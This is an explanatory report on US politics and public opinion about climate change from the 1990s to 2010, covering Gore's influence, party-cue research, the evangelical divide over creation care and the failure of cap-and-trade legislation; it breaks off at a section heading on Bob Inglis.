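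Grant Jacobsen's *The Al Gore Effect* (2011) tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* changed behavior, using purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to other areas. There was little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. Offset buyers are a small and unusual group, so the result is weak evidence of how Republicans responded to the film.

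The film's effect on national opinion is harder to isolate. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 36% in March 2006, two months before the film opened, and to 41% in March 2007. Most of the increase therefore came before the film, though the film may have contributed to the rest. By 2010 the share had fallen back to 28%.

Between 2001 and 2008, the gap between Democrats and Republicans nearly tripled on Gallup's question about whether global warming had begun, mostly because more Democrats came to believe it had.

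Pew asked a different question, whether there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming. The share of Republicans who said yes fell from 62% in January 2007 to 49% in April 2008. During those 15 months, Gore's film won an Academy Award and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. The timing fits a backlash against Gore fairly well. But the share fell further, to 35%, by October 2009, when Gore was less prominent and Congress was debating Obama's climate policy. Belief also fell among Democrats and independents that year, so part of the later decline must have had a cause that affected everyone, such as the recession.

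Voters' reactions to Gore's Nobel Prize differed by party. Gallup found that 24% of Republicans thought he should have received it and 40% thought he shouldn't, compared with 64% and 10% of Democrats, according to Big Think's *Only 24% of Republicans Believe Gore Deserves Nobel*. Still, 36% of Republicans had no opinion.

Gore knew that he needed Republican allies. In 2008 his climate campaign produced an advertisement in which Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, sat on a love seat and called for action on climate change. Gingrich repudiated the advertisement in 2011, as Turcotte recounts in *The love seat*. Conservative writers still treat Gore as the face of the issue. The Washington Examiner's *Al Gore* page lists a January 2026 article marking the 20th anniversary of *An Inconvenient Truth* with an "inconvenient fact-check".

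### Testing the backlash explanation

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have made the most direct case for a backlash. For their 2018 article, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, they examined about 8,000 print, broadcast and cable stories on climate change. In his dissertation, which covers the same ground, Stecula concludes that as the issue became more prominent, a growing share of the coverage featured politicians from one party or the other. Audiences therefore had many more chances to learn which side each party was on.

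Voters might have ignored these cues in the news, so Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether climate skepticism rose and fell with the cues. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of skepticism for every quarter from 2001 to 2014 and every year from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure what the news contained in the same periods.

Pollsters seldom ask exactly the same question for decades, so researchers have to combine different questions into one series. They usually measure how the answers to each question change over time, then link those changes together. Suppose the share of doubters rises from 20% to 22% between 2005 and 2006 on one question, and from 40% to 50% between 2006 and 2007 on another. Those are relative increases of 10% and 25%, so an index that starts at 100 in 2005 would reach 110 in 2006 and 137.5 in 2007, even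 though neither question covered all three years.

Merkley and Stecula found that changes in climate skepticism, among both Republican voters and the whole public, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Republicans tended to be more skeptical when the news contained more Democratic messages about climate change. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a response to cues from the opposing party.

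An earlier time series also suggests that politicians influenced public opinion. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that cues from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern. News coverage also mattered, but it largely depended on what politicians were doing. Extreme weather had no effect, and efforts to inform the public about the science had very little.

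The main weakness of this method is that it can't easily separate influences that rise and fall together. Democrats talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when Republican politicians, industry lobbyists and Fox hosts attack it most. Fourteen years of quarterly data provide only 56 observations, and the annual series has only 29. National totals also can't show whether the Republicans who heard Democratic messages were the ones who became more doubtful.

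### Climate change and evolution

Conservatives may have doubted climate science because they distrust science generally, as many also reject evolution. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared doubts about the two subjects. If doubt comes from political messages, conservatives who follow the news closely should be the most doubtful, whereas following the news should make little difference if doubt comes from religion or upbringing.

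Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about climate change among conservatives, but it made no difference to their doubt about evolution. So conservatives seem to have learned their doubts about warming from politics, which they didn't need to do with evolution.

In the 1990s, before the media depicted climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservative psychology made skepticism inevitable. Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where political interest predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

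Tesler's results support both explanations of Republican doubt, because a conservative who follows the news hears from Democratic politicians, Republican politicians and conservative commentators. The results are stronger evidence that political messages caused the doubt than that any particular messages did.

### Experiments with party cues

Experiments can separate the messages by controlling what each person reads. Merkley and Stecula tested party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They present the results as further evidence that cues cause skepticism. People who take surveys on the site tend to be younger and more liberal than the country overall, so the Republicans among them may not be typical.

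Results from a national experiment by Tesler suggest that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. They also suggest that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not have the same effect on doubts about evolution.

In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland varied who delivered an appeal about climate change. Their 1,850 participants read about a threat to either the environment or national security, in a text attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Appeals from Republican and military leaders could have more impact. Each of the eight combinations of threat and source had only about 230 people, so differences between particular groups of voters are uncertain.

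Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Vandeweerdt ran two preregistered experiments, one with a national sample and one on Mechanical Turk. In both, learning where politicians stood did not change people's opinions. Telling them that almost everyone in their own party, or in the other party, agreed on an issue also made no noticeable difference. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) likewise found that party cues in real news stories barely changed people's views on policy, though that study was not about climate change.

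The timing of these failures makes them weaker evidence against the backlash explanation. By the late 2010s most Americans already knew what each party thought about global warming, so they learned little from one more cue. Many would have learned something new from it in 1997 or 2006. Vandeweerdt concludes that the effect of cues depends heavily on context. But the experiments still count against any theory in which voters simply adopt whatever position their leaders announce.

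### How far the explanations compete

The media and backlash explanations make opposite predictions about Republicans who watched CNN or MSNBC. Those channels treated warming as a serious problem and reported what Democrats said about it, largely without ridicule. If Democratic cues alone repelled Republicans, the heaviest viewers should have been especially skeptical. In Feldman's survey, they were less skeptical than other Republicans. Moderate Republicans' preference for those channels may explain some of the difference, but the result still counts against the strongest version of the backlash explanation.

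The Kyoto debate is a problem for the strongest version of the media explanation. Few news stories in late 1997 questioned whether warming was real, yet strong Republicans became less likely to expect future warming. Some of them may have been listening to Limbaugh, but most of the news available to them showed Democrats calling for action rather than skeptics disputing the science.

Republicans often received Democratic cues and conservative commentary together. On the day the Nobel committee announced Gore's prize, the hosts of the morning show *Fox & Friends* told viewers how to interpret it, with talking points much like those on *Fox News Sunday*. A viewer who came away more doubtful might have been reacting to Gore, to the hosts or to both. Such a broadcast could accurately be counted as either a Democratic cue or conservative media.

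Republican politicians used Gore, too. Guber notes that when a snowstorm hit Washington in 2010, Senator Jim Inhofe's family built an igloo and named it "Al Gore's New Home". *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of how members of Congress talked about climate change from 1996 to 2015, found that Democrats tended to stress the weight of scientific evidence, while Republicans relied more on anecdotes. Republicans could see from the igloo, without any scientific argument, that global warming was Gore's issue and that they could laugh at it.

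Conservative media probably turned Republicans' dislike of Gore into disbelief in warming. Republicans had reasons to dislike Gore without Fox's help, but disliking a politician doesn't ordinarily make people deny a physical fact. Someone they trusted also had to tell them that the fact was in dispute. But skeptics had been disputing it since 1989 with little effect on voters, and their arguments became much more persuasive to Republicans once belief in warming was associated with Democrats.

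Republican leaders could have interrupted this process. Until 2008 their public messages were mixed, and their presidential nominee that year, John McCain, supported cap and trade. On Gallup's question, about two-thirds of the decline in Republican belief between 2001 and 2010 came after 2008, when hardly any prominent Republican was still arguing for action.

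## 2002–2015: how evangelical Christians divided over climate change

In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders called for a federal law to limit carbon dioxide. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, and white evangelicals are among the most loyal Republican voters. They have their own colleges, charities, magazines and radio stations. An evangelical could therefore hear the case for limiting global warming from a pastor instead of Al Gore, and as a Christian duty instead of a Democratic policy.

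Environmental groups expected coal-state Democrats to vote against any climate law, so they needed Republican votes. To win them, they looked for allies among business leaders and evangelicals (Bean and Teles 2015, *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*).

Bean and Teles describe evangelicals as an "anchor group" of the Republican Party. Such a group has great influence over its party, but the party's other supporters expect it to discourage dissent that threatens them. Evangelical organizations put abortion, sexual morality and religious liberty first. Climate policy wasn't among their priorities, and it threatened the coalition's energy companies and free-market supporters.

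### The case for creation care

Jim Ball, a minister who ran the Evangelical Environmental Network, made the case for acting on climate change to the Senate environment committee in June 2007. According to the transcript, *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming* (2011), he started from the commands to love God and one's neighbor. He said Jesus taught that whatever people do to "the least of these", they do to him. He argued that Christians should treat the Earth as Christ would, because Genesis makes humans its stewards and the New Testament teaches that all things belong to Christ.

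Ball then added a factual claim from the IPCC, that warming would bring hunger, drought and disease, mostly to poor people. He told the senators about Anna Nangolol, a teenager in northwestern Kenya whose family's herds were not recovering from a long drought. If Christians must care for people like her, and emissions harm them, Christians must help cut emissions. Ball called warming "the major relief and development problem of the 21st century". The heads of several evangelical aid charities, including World Vision, had signed the 2006 statement.

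The signers' group, the Evangelical Climate Initiative, wanted the United States to cut emissions by about 80% by 2050. It supported cap and trade, with help for poor households facing higher energy bills.

### The case against it

Russell Moore, a dean at a Southern Baptist seminary, told the same hearing that Southern Baptists also believed in caring for the Earth. He didn't deny that humans might be causing some of the warming. But he argued that the Bible contains no climate policy and that attaching verses to a bill could trivialize the Christian message. He also worried that climate policy would lead to population control and slow the development of poor countries.

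The theologian Calvin Beisner, who had defended free markets against left-leaning evangelicals since the 1980s, founded the Cornwall Alliance in 2005. He first called it the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, and started it with help from the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, a conservative organization that opposes environmentalism.

Cornwall bases part of its case on divine providence, the belief that God sustains the world. Its December 2009 declaration described the Earth as "robust, resilient, self-regulating, and self-correcting", according to the Christian website Crosswalk. On this view, a wise designer would not have made a planet that a modest change in the air could ruin. But no one can work out from a belief in providence how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. John Houghton, who led the IPCC's scientific assessment until 2002, was also an evangelical.

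Cornwall also argued that climate policy would hurt the poor. Beisner reasoned that every business needs energy, so making it expensive raises the price of food, clothing and shelter and slows economic growth. Money spent on cutting emissions also can't be spent on electricity, clean water and sanitation. This was Cornwall's strongest argument, because Ball's side also judged policies by their effect on the poor. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether warming or expensive energy would hurt the poor more. The Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries had partly addressed the objection.

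Finally, Beisner saw environmentalism as a rival faith. In *The Competing World Views of Environmentalism and Christianity*, he called it the "most comprehensive substitute in the world today for Christianity". Someone who accepts this has a reason to distrust climate advocates, even Christian ones, regardless of their evidence.

### The Evangelical Climate Initiative and its opponents

Creation care had one earlier political success, in 1996, when a few evangelicals attracted national publicity by defending the Endangered Species Act as "the Noah's ark of our day." Bean and Teles doubt that this changed any votes in Congress, but environmental foundations learned from it that reporters listened when conservative Christians defended nature.

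In 2002 Ball drove a hybrid car from Texas to Washington under the slogan "What Would Jesus Drive?" That July, at a conference in Oxford, Houghton changed Richard Cizik's mind about climate change. Cizik was the chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which represented more than 40 denominations. He called the change a "conversion" and bought a Prius, according to Religion Lab's *God Green* (2021).

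In June 2004 the NAE and Ball's network held a conference where evangelical leaders set a goal of agreeing on a climate statement within a year, but they didn't meet it. In January 2006 Beisner's group published a letter asking the NAE to take no position, and leaders of the NAE's member denominations got a round of calls asking for the same thing. Cizik withdrew his name from the statement that Ball's network was about to release.

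The Evangelical Climate Initiative published the statement on February 8. Its signers included Rick Warren, a California pastor and bestselling author, and the presidents of several Christian colleges. The Hewlett and Energy Foundations paid for the campaign. In March, Baptist Press ran an article headlined "Pro-Abortion Foundation Aided Evangelical Climate Effort", which tied the initiative to abortion, the issue that mattered most to many evangelicals.

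Cizik remained the most visible evangelical advocate, and Vanity Fair photographed him appearing to walk on water. In March 2007 James Dobson, founder of the Christian media ministry Focus on the Family, and 24 other conservatives publicly called for Cizik's resignation, but the NAE kept him. At the June hearing Senator Jim Inhofe displayed the photograph and described evangelical climate activism as an attempt to "divide and conquer".

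At first the initiative kept growing. By the time of the hearing, 20 more leaders had signed and three had withdrawn. But recruitment had slowed, and the dispute was spreading to the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, with about 16 million members. In March 2008 Jonathan Merritt, a young Southern Baptist writer, published a climate declaration signed by several of the convention's leaders. Merritt recalls that just before the launch, a caller passed on a threat from Richard Land, who ran the convention's policy office. If Merritt went ahead, Land would email every Southern Baptist to dispute his right to speak for them.

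### Cizik's departure

On December 2, 2008, Cizik gave a long interview to National Public Radio, mostly about the environment. Asked about same-sex marriage, he said he was "shifting" and now believed in civil unions. He resigned eight days later.

Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008) shows that the immediate cause of Cizik's resignation was civil unions. Leith Anderson, the NAE's president, explained that the 2007 complaints had come from outsiders, while this time the NAE's own members objected. He added that marriage mattered more to most of them than any particular stance on the climate. People sometimes say Cizik lost his job over climate change, and the introduction to Bean and Teles's report gives that impression, though their later account mentions civil unions.

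The climate dispute probably left Cizik with fewer defenders. Charles Colson, an evangelical leader who had criticized the attention paid to Cizik's climate work, said Cizik had been separating himself from mainstream evangelical belief for some time. But the NAE had kept Cizik through two years of attacks over global warming, so disagreeing with the party's position on climate was evidently not enough to make him lose his job.

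### Why the signers didn't fight back

None of the prominent pastors who signed the 2006 statement publicly criticized Dobson for attacking Cizik. Bean and Teles conclude that the initiative had "convening power", the ability to bring leaders together, but lacked "mobilized power", a base of supporters willing to fight for the cause. Few signers had planned to do more than lend their names. An editor at Christianity Today called himself "part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures".

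Their congregations hadn't asked for a climate campaign either. Joel Hunter, one of the best-known signers, led a Florida church of more than 20,000 people, but the assistant pastor who ran its creation care work avoided mentioning climate change for fear of putting members off. Peter Illyn, an evangelical environmentalist, said that groups like Cornwall "don't have to win the debate. They just have to create a debate". A busy pastor who saw Christians arguing over atmospheric studies would choose a less contentious cause, such as digging a well in Africa.

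The opposition had help from the rest of the Republican coalition. Barrett Duke, Land's policy director, told Bean and Teles that he had been open to the case for action when he attended the 2004 conference. He then heard Beisner question the science at a Heritage Foundation event. Duke remembered asking himself, "suppose they are right. What's their solution?" The solution seemed to him to be trillions of dollars in spending and millions of lost jobs. By 2006 he had decided that humans weren't causing the warming.

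This resembles solution aversion, although Duke had also heard scientific objections and was describing his reasoning years later. He recalled that fiscal conservatives were more worried about Cizik than religious leaders were, and that they raised the matter at conservative policy lunches in Washington. Duke had no obvious reason to exaggerate outside pressure on his own organization, so his account is fairly good evidence of that pressure.

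Cornwall's position hardened after Cizik left. It had earlier accepted that humans might be responsible for a good part of recent warming, but in 2009 Beisner told Kelly, a Baptist Press editor, that humans were "at most a minor contributor". In 2010 the group released *Resisting the Green Dragon*, a 12-part video series for churches. Hempel, MacIlroy and Smith found four connected themes in it: that environmentalism is not science, that it is a religion, that it threatens Christianity, and that it threatens freedom. Land appeared in the series, although his own office had acknowledged a probable human contribution to climate change in a policy statement dated 2005.

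The broadcaster Pat Robertson appeared in an advertisement for climate action in 2008 and denied that climate change was real in 2012. The NAE endorsed climate action in 2015, according to an article reposted by Lethal Heating (2017), but by then no climate bill in Congress had a chance of passing.

### What evangelicals believed

Ellison Research polled evangelicals in September 2005, before the initiative began. Ball gave the overall results to the Senate, and Christianity Today (2006) reported the results for political conservatives.

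| Ellison poll, 2005 | All evangelicals | Politically conservative evangelicals |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing the problem today, so we must start addressing it | 63% | 49% |
| Would support steps now, even at a high economic cost | 51% | 44% |

The second row probably overstates support. The polling company's president explained that the conservatives were answering on the assumption that global warming was happening, was mainly due to humans and would be a serious threat within their lifetimes, so someone who doubted all this could still have said yes. Even so, evangelicals in 2005 were far from united against climate action.

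Evangelicals also differed among themselves in ways that their shared religion doesn't easily explain. If conservatives made up half the sample, about 77% of the other evangelicals must have agreed with the first statement, 28 points more than among the conservatives. Views also differed by age. In a 2007 Pew poll that Ball cited, 59% of evangelicals aged 18 to 30 thought the country was losing ground on environmental problems, compared with 37% of older evangelicals.

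By 2014, close to a third of white evangelicals accepted the scientific consensus and were very concerned, according to a survey by the Public Religion Research Institute. Its question was more demanding than Ellison's, so the two polls can't be used to measure how far opinion fell. But white evangelicals were the most skeptical major religious group in the country.

### Theology or party

One popular explanation is that evangelicals expect Jesus to return soon and so see little point in protecting the Earth. Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion, traced its popularity to a 1981 remark by James Watt, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, which the press took out of context. Veldman found the rest of the evidence for this explanation "anecdotal", according to a review of her book in Reading Religion.

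Researchers often try to separate religion from politics by comparing evangelicals with other people in the same party. Suppose 30% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats accept that humans are warming the planet, whatever their religion. If 80% of evangelicals and 40% of other people are Republicans, and the rest are Democrats, then 40% of evangelicals and 60% of other people will accept it. That 20-point gap disappears within each party.

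Religion may still have played a part. Preachers may have helped to make evangelicals Republican, or religious broadcasters may have spread doubt that other Republicans then picked up. The comparison shows whether evangelicals differ from other members of their party today, not why they became skeptical. Veldman similarly argues that statistical studies of evangelicals' environmental views tend to ignore the movement's political history.

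Party seems to explain evangelicals' doubts about climate change better than doctrine does. Evangelicals already believed in the Second Coming in 2005, when most of those in Ellison's poll wanted to start addressing global warming. Zaleha and Szasz (2015), in *Why conservative Christians don't believe in climate change*, also found that evangelical leaders' statements closely resembled the arguments of secular skeptics. If scripture had been the main source of the leaders' doubts, they would probably have relied less on the same claims about data and costs. Theology may still have made some evangelicals more receptive to these arguments. Cizik blames both distrust of scientists and rigid fundamentalism.

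### Veldman's fieldwork and religious media

Veldman interviewed evangelicals in Georgia in 2011 and 2012 for *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019). Their skepticism came more from "embattlement", the feeling that a hostile secular culture threatens Christians, than from a belief in the approaching end times, though some thought the end times made climate change unimportant. They accepted mainstream science on most subjects, with evolution the main exception. None brought up the Evangelical Climate Initiative, although Ball had estimated that its message reached more than 30 million Americans.

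Veldman explains in *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, an interview with Crews (2019), how skepticism came to seem the proper Christian view. Leaders of the Christian Right, the network of groups that organizes evangelicals for conservative causes, first tried to stop the initiative privately. After the Southern Baptist declaration of 2008, they turned to their own television and radio programs, which had audiences of thousands or millions. They disputed the science, questioned advocates' motives and occasionally hinted that those motives were anti-Christian, but they seldom called belief in global warming a heresy.

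Conservative evangelicals therefore got what Veldman calls a "double dose" of skepticism, from religious programs and from secular conservative media such as Fox News. This could explain why they became more skeptical than other conservatives. But Veldman began the interviews about three years after the campaign started, so there are no interviews from before the campaign to compare them with. Many interviewees also gave non-religious reasons for their doubts, and they could have heard those reasons from either source.

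### Whether a trusted group can resist its party

The initiative's failure is weaker evidence that a trusted group can't change its party's position than it first appears. Most evangelicals may never have heard their own leaders argue for climate action, and those who did could hear equally trusted leaders reject it. A pastor's signature on a statement in Washington is also a much weaker signal than years of sermons on the subject from the same pastor.

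Bean and Teles believe that a longer effort in churches and Christian colleges might have kept the Southern Baptist leadership neutral. As an encouraging example, they cite an interfaith group in Georgia that ran energy audits in Southern Baptist churches and taught members how to save power at home. Lay leaders from five of the churches then telephoned their electricity cooperative to oppose three planned coal plants, and their calls helped shut down two of the projects. But the organizers had kept the campaign apolitical, and opposing a local power plant is easier than supporting a national limit on carbon.

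Bean and Teles also argue that the threat to energy companies and free-market conservatives alone was enough to explain the backlash. If so, a larger movement might only have provoked a stronger response. Evangelicals did change their views on AIDS, and some campaigned for criminal justice reform, but no major part of the Republican coalition opposed them on those issues. A trusted group can probably move its party most easily on issues like these. On climate, evangelical leaders could dissent for a while, but they would have needed followers who cared as much about the issue as their opponents did.

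## 2003–2010: cap and trade in Congress and the Republican reversal

In October 2003, Senators John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, got the Senate to vote on a limit on greenhouse gases, which failed 43 to 55. In 2009 the House passed a similar limit, but the Senate never voted on it, and by then McCain had stopped supporting such bills. Politicians, broadcasters, activists and voters all changed their positions in those years, so it helps to work out who changed first.

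### The bipartisan bills

McCain and Lieberman proposed cap and trade, the method that had worked for acid rain. In the 2003 Senate vote, 36 Democrats and 6 Republicans voted for it and 10 Democrats and 45 Republicans voted against it, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). Most of the 10 Democrats came from states that depended on coal, oil, farming or cars, such as West Virginia, Louisiana, North Dakota and Michigan. McCain promised to try again. "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

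The second attempt, in June 2005, lost by a wider margin, 38 to 60. It included subsidies for nuclear power, which drove away some Democrats. Four who had supported the first version opposed this one, while Republican support stayed at six votes, according to Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005).

On the same day, senators voted 53 to 44 to keep a nonbinding resolution in favour of mandatory limits, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming*. Democrats and their one independent ally held 45 seats, so at least eight Republicans must have voted to keep it. In June 2007, the House voted 274 to 153 to keep a similar resolution. Given the number of House Democrats, at least 40 Republicans must have voted to keep it. Those Republicans had accepted limits in principle, but the resolutions didn't limit emissions.

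Lieberman's partner on the 2008 bill was John Warner, a Virginia Republican who had voted against the 2003 version. The 2008 bill got 48 votes to 36, short of the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill. Supporters said that at least six absent senators would have voted yes if the result had been close, but 54 votes would still have been too few. Members of Congress gave more speeches on climate that week than at any other time between 1996 and 2015, according to *Time to Wake Up*. Gasoline was approaching $4 a gallon, and Democrats stayed largely silent while Republicans attacked the bill, so anyone following the debate would have heard much more about the costs of cap and trade than about its purpose.

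McCain, by then the Republican candidate for president, missed the vote. He still supported cap and trade in principle, although his rivals for the nomination had attacked him for it. One of them, Mitt Romney, had been open to the idea as governor of Massachusetts but now called it a huge tax increase. Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate, also supported cap and trade. That same year, Newt Gingrich sat beside Nancy Pelosi in Gore's advertisement. Environmental groups could reasonably think that both parties were coming to support action on climate change.

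The political scientist Theda Skocpol argues in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that they misread McCain. In 2007 his score from the League of Conservation Voters fell below that of his party's leaders, and he later chose Sarah Palin, the governor of Alaska, who doubted climate science and wanted more oil drilling, as his running mate. The score exaggerates his change of position, because the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment and McCain was often away campaigning. His choice of Palin is better evidence that he thought his party wanted something else.

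### Coal, factories and farms

A cap on carbon dioxide costs most in places that burn a lot of fossil fuel. In *Carbon Geography*, Cragg, Zhou and colleagues mapped emissions per person using a detailed 2002 inventory. Emissions were low on the West Coast and in New England, which relied more on hydroelectric power and natural gas. They were high in the Midwest, which got much of its electricity from coal, and along the Gulf of Mexico, with its oil refineries. Sparsely populated mountain states also had high emissions per person because they generated power for their neighbors.

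These differences cut across party lines. Democrats represented many coal and factory districts. The average Democrat on the House subcommittee that drafted the 2009 climate bill represented a district with emissions per person 31% above the average for House Democrats, according to Grist's *Carbon geography* (2009). Grist's *More Dems near the center* (2009) reported that Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Agriculture Committee, threatened to derail the bill if it wasn't generous enough to agribusiness.

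### The House vote on Waxman–Markey

The 2009 bill was called Waxman–Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. It would have cut greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, 211 Democrats and eight Republicans voted yes, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans voted no. If four of the eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed.

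Cragg and colleagues compared the districts of members who voted yes with the districts of those who voted no. They did the same for a vote unrelated to carbon, the House vote on Obama's health care law in March 2010.

| District average | Climate: yes | Climate: no | Health care: yes | Health care: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions per person (tons) | 3.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Household income | $58,343 | $55,137 | $57,302 | $56,135 |

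Opponents of the climate bill came from districts with almost twice the emissions per person. But so, nearly, did opponents of the health care law, because conservative districts tend to have high emissions. To separate the two influences, Cragg and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

Probability of a yes vote = F(b₁ × income + b₂ × emissions + b₃ × ideology + b₄ × other traits)

The b's measure how much each trait matters when the others stay the same, and F turns the total into a probability. Ideology is a score that political scientists calculate from all of a member's votes in Congress.

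Doubling a district's emissions per person lowered the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points. Making the member one standard deviation more conservative lowered it by 60 points. One standard deviation is a bit more than half the distance between the average member who voted yes and the average member who voted no. Members from richer districts were also more likely to vote yes.

The effect of emissions is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In some versions of the equation, the researchers added industry's share of a district's emissions, and the effect of total emissions shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Members from districts with a higher industrial share were more likely to vote no, so factories may have mattered more than coal-fired power plants. That would make sense, because utilities can often pass higher costs on to their customers with regulators'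 permission, while a steel mill may lose business to foreign competitors.

The health care vote served as a check. If emissions had predicted that vote too, they would probably have been a proxy for something else, such as rural conservatism. The estimated effect on the health care vote was about half as large and not statistically significant. Cragg and colleagues found this encouraging, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal.

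The importance of ideology is also hard to interpret, because by 2009 almost every Republican in Congress scored as more conservative than almost every Democrat, and the equation didn't include party separately. A large effect of "ideology" therefore includes whatever pressure party leaders, donors and primary voters put on members.

### What Democrats from coal districts got for their votes

Grist listed nine Democrats, mostly from rural districts, whom a statistical ranking had placed at the exact center of the House on carbon. One was Rick Boucher, who represented the coalfields of southwestern Virginia and became the main negotiator for coal interests on the committee.

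The biggest concession was that the House bill gave away about 85% of the permits in the early years, although Obama had wanted to auction all of them. Local electric utilities received the largest share, on condition that they used its value to protect their customers from higher costs. If permits cost $15 a ton and a utility had to buy all of them, a household whose electricity produced ten tons of carbon dioxide a year would pay $150 more a year. If the utility got 70% of the permits free and passed on the saving, the household would pay $45 more.

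The sponsors also lowered the 2020 target from 20% to 17% and set aside money for capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants. Companies could meet much of their obligation with offsets, which are payments for emission cuts outside the cap, such as those on farms. Peterson won a rule that put the Agriculture Department, rather than the EPA, in charge of farm offsets. Boucher and Peterson voted yes, but seven of Grist's nine Democrats voted no. A few others, such as Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, voted no because they thought the bill had become too weak.

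The concessions made the bill cheap for most households. The EPA estimated that it would cost them between $80 and $111 a year, according to EESI (2009), an energy policy institute. Opponents said it would cost up to $3,100, which they calculated by dividing the expected value of the permits by the number of households, without subtracting any money that would be returned. The Heritage Foundation published estimates of job losses for every congressional district. It described the average as equivalent to more than 52 mass layoffs of at least 50 workers each, or about 2,600 jobs per district.

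These attacks were easier to understand than the bill. In a May 2009 poll that Skocpol cites, only 24% of respondents said they knew what "cap and trade" meant. Giving permits to companies had helped win votes in the House, but few voters could name anything they would gain from the bill.

### What came before the reversal and what came after

| Date | Event or survey result |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | 62% of Republicans tell Pew there is solid evidence of warming |
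| June 2007 | At least 40 House Republicans back mandatory limits in a nonbinding vote |
| December 2007 | The recession begins |
| April 2008 | 49% of Republicans see solid evidence |
| September 2008 | The financial crisis becomes acute |
| February 2009 | The first Tea Party protests |
| June 2009 | Eight House Republicans vote for Waxman–Markey |
| October 2009 | 35% of Republicans see solid evidence |
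| November 2009 | Climate scientists' emails leak |
| April 2010 | Lindsey Graham leaves the Senate talks |
| June 2010 | Bob Inglis loses his primary |
| July 2010 | Senate leaders give up on the bill |

Republicans in Congress had turned against environmental laws long before these events. The gap between the parties' League of Conservation Voters scores grew between 1990 and 2010, and by Skocpol's averages, more than three-quarters of that growth came in the 1990s. After 2007, the remaining Republican supporters of a carbon limit gave up, and many Republican voters stopped believing in the problem.

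About half of the fall in Republican belief between January 2007 and October 2009 had happened by April 2008. Skocpol attributes this early decline to conservative media. She relies on Frederick Mayer, a political scientist who read television transcripts from February 2007, when the IPCC published a major report. Fox News covered the report straightforwardly on the evening of February 2, but later that night began describing it as a hoax or a left-wing religion. Fox ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Skocpol's own chart of this coverage is less useful because she counts every story about conflict over climate change as adding to doubt, even stories exposing companies that funded denial.

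#### The recession

Many Americans had more urgent worries than the climate once they started losing their jobs. As evidence, Cragg and colleagues cite Google data showing that people searched less for "global warming" in states where unemployment rose. Skocpol replies that the House passed Waxman–Markey during the recession and that Congress passed the health care law soon after it. She also describes the economy's effect on public concern as modest, but the study she cites, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, ranked the economy as one of the two largest influences.

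The recession may help explain why belief in warming fell in both parties in 2009, but not why it fell so much more among Republicans, since Democrats lost jobs too.

#### The Tea Party and the no-climate-tax pledge

The Tea Party was a conservative protest movement that started after a television commentator, Rick Santelli, attacked Obama's aid to homeowners on February 19, 2009. Activists formed about 900 local groups. They opposed government spending, the health care plan and cap and trade, and they distrusted Republicans who bargained with Obama. National organizations with rich donors gave the local groups money and publicity. One of these organizations was Americans for Prosperity, funded by the brothers Charles and David Koch.

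Americans for Prosperity launched its No Climate Tax Pledge in 2008, before the Tea Party existed. Politicians who signed it promised to oppose any climate legislation that would increase the government's total revenue. The pledge allowed a carbon tax if Congress cut other taxes by the same amount, but few signers wanted one. Activists could use the pledge to tell which candidates were on their side.

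The Tea Party doesn't explain the House vote on Waxman–Markey very well. Republican leaders had decided from the start of Obama's presidency to oppose his main proposals, and 168 Republicans voted against the bill before the angriest protests, at town hall meetings in August 2009. The movement had more influence on the Senate. McCain faced a primary challenge in 2010 from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative talk radio host, which gave him good reason not to help pass a climate bill that year.

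#### Bob Inglis

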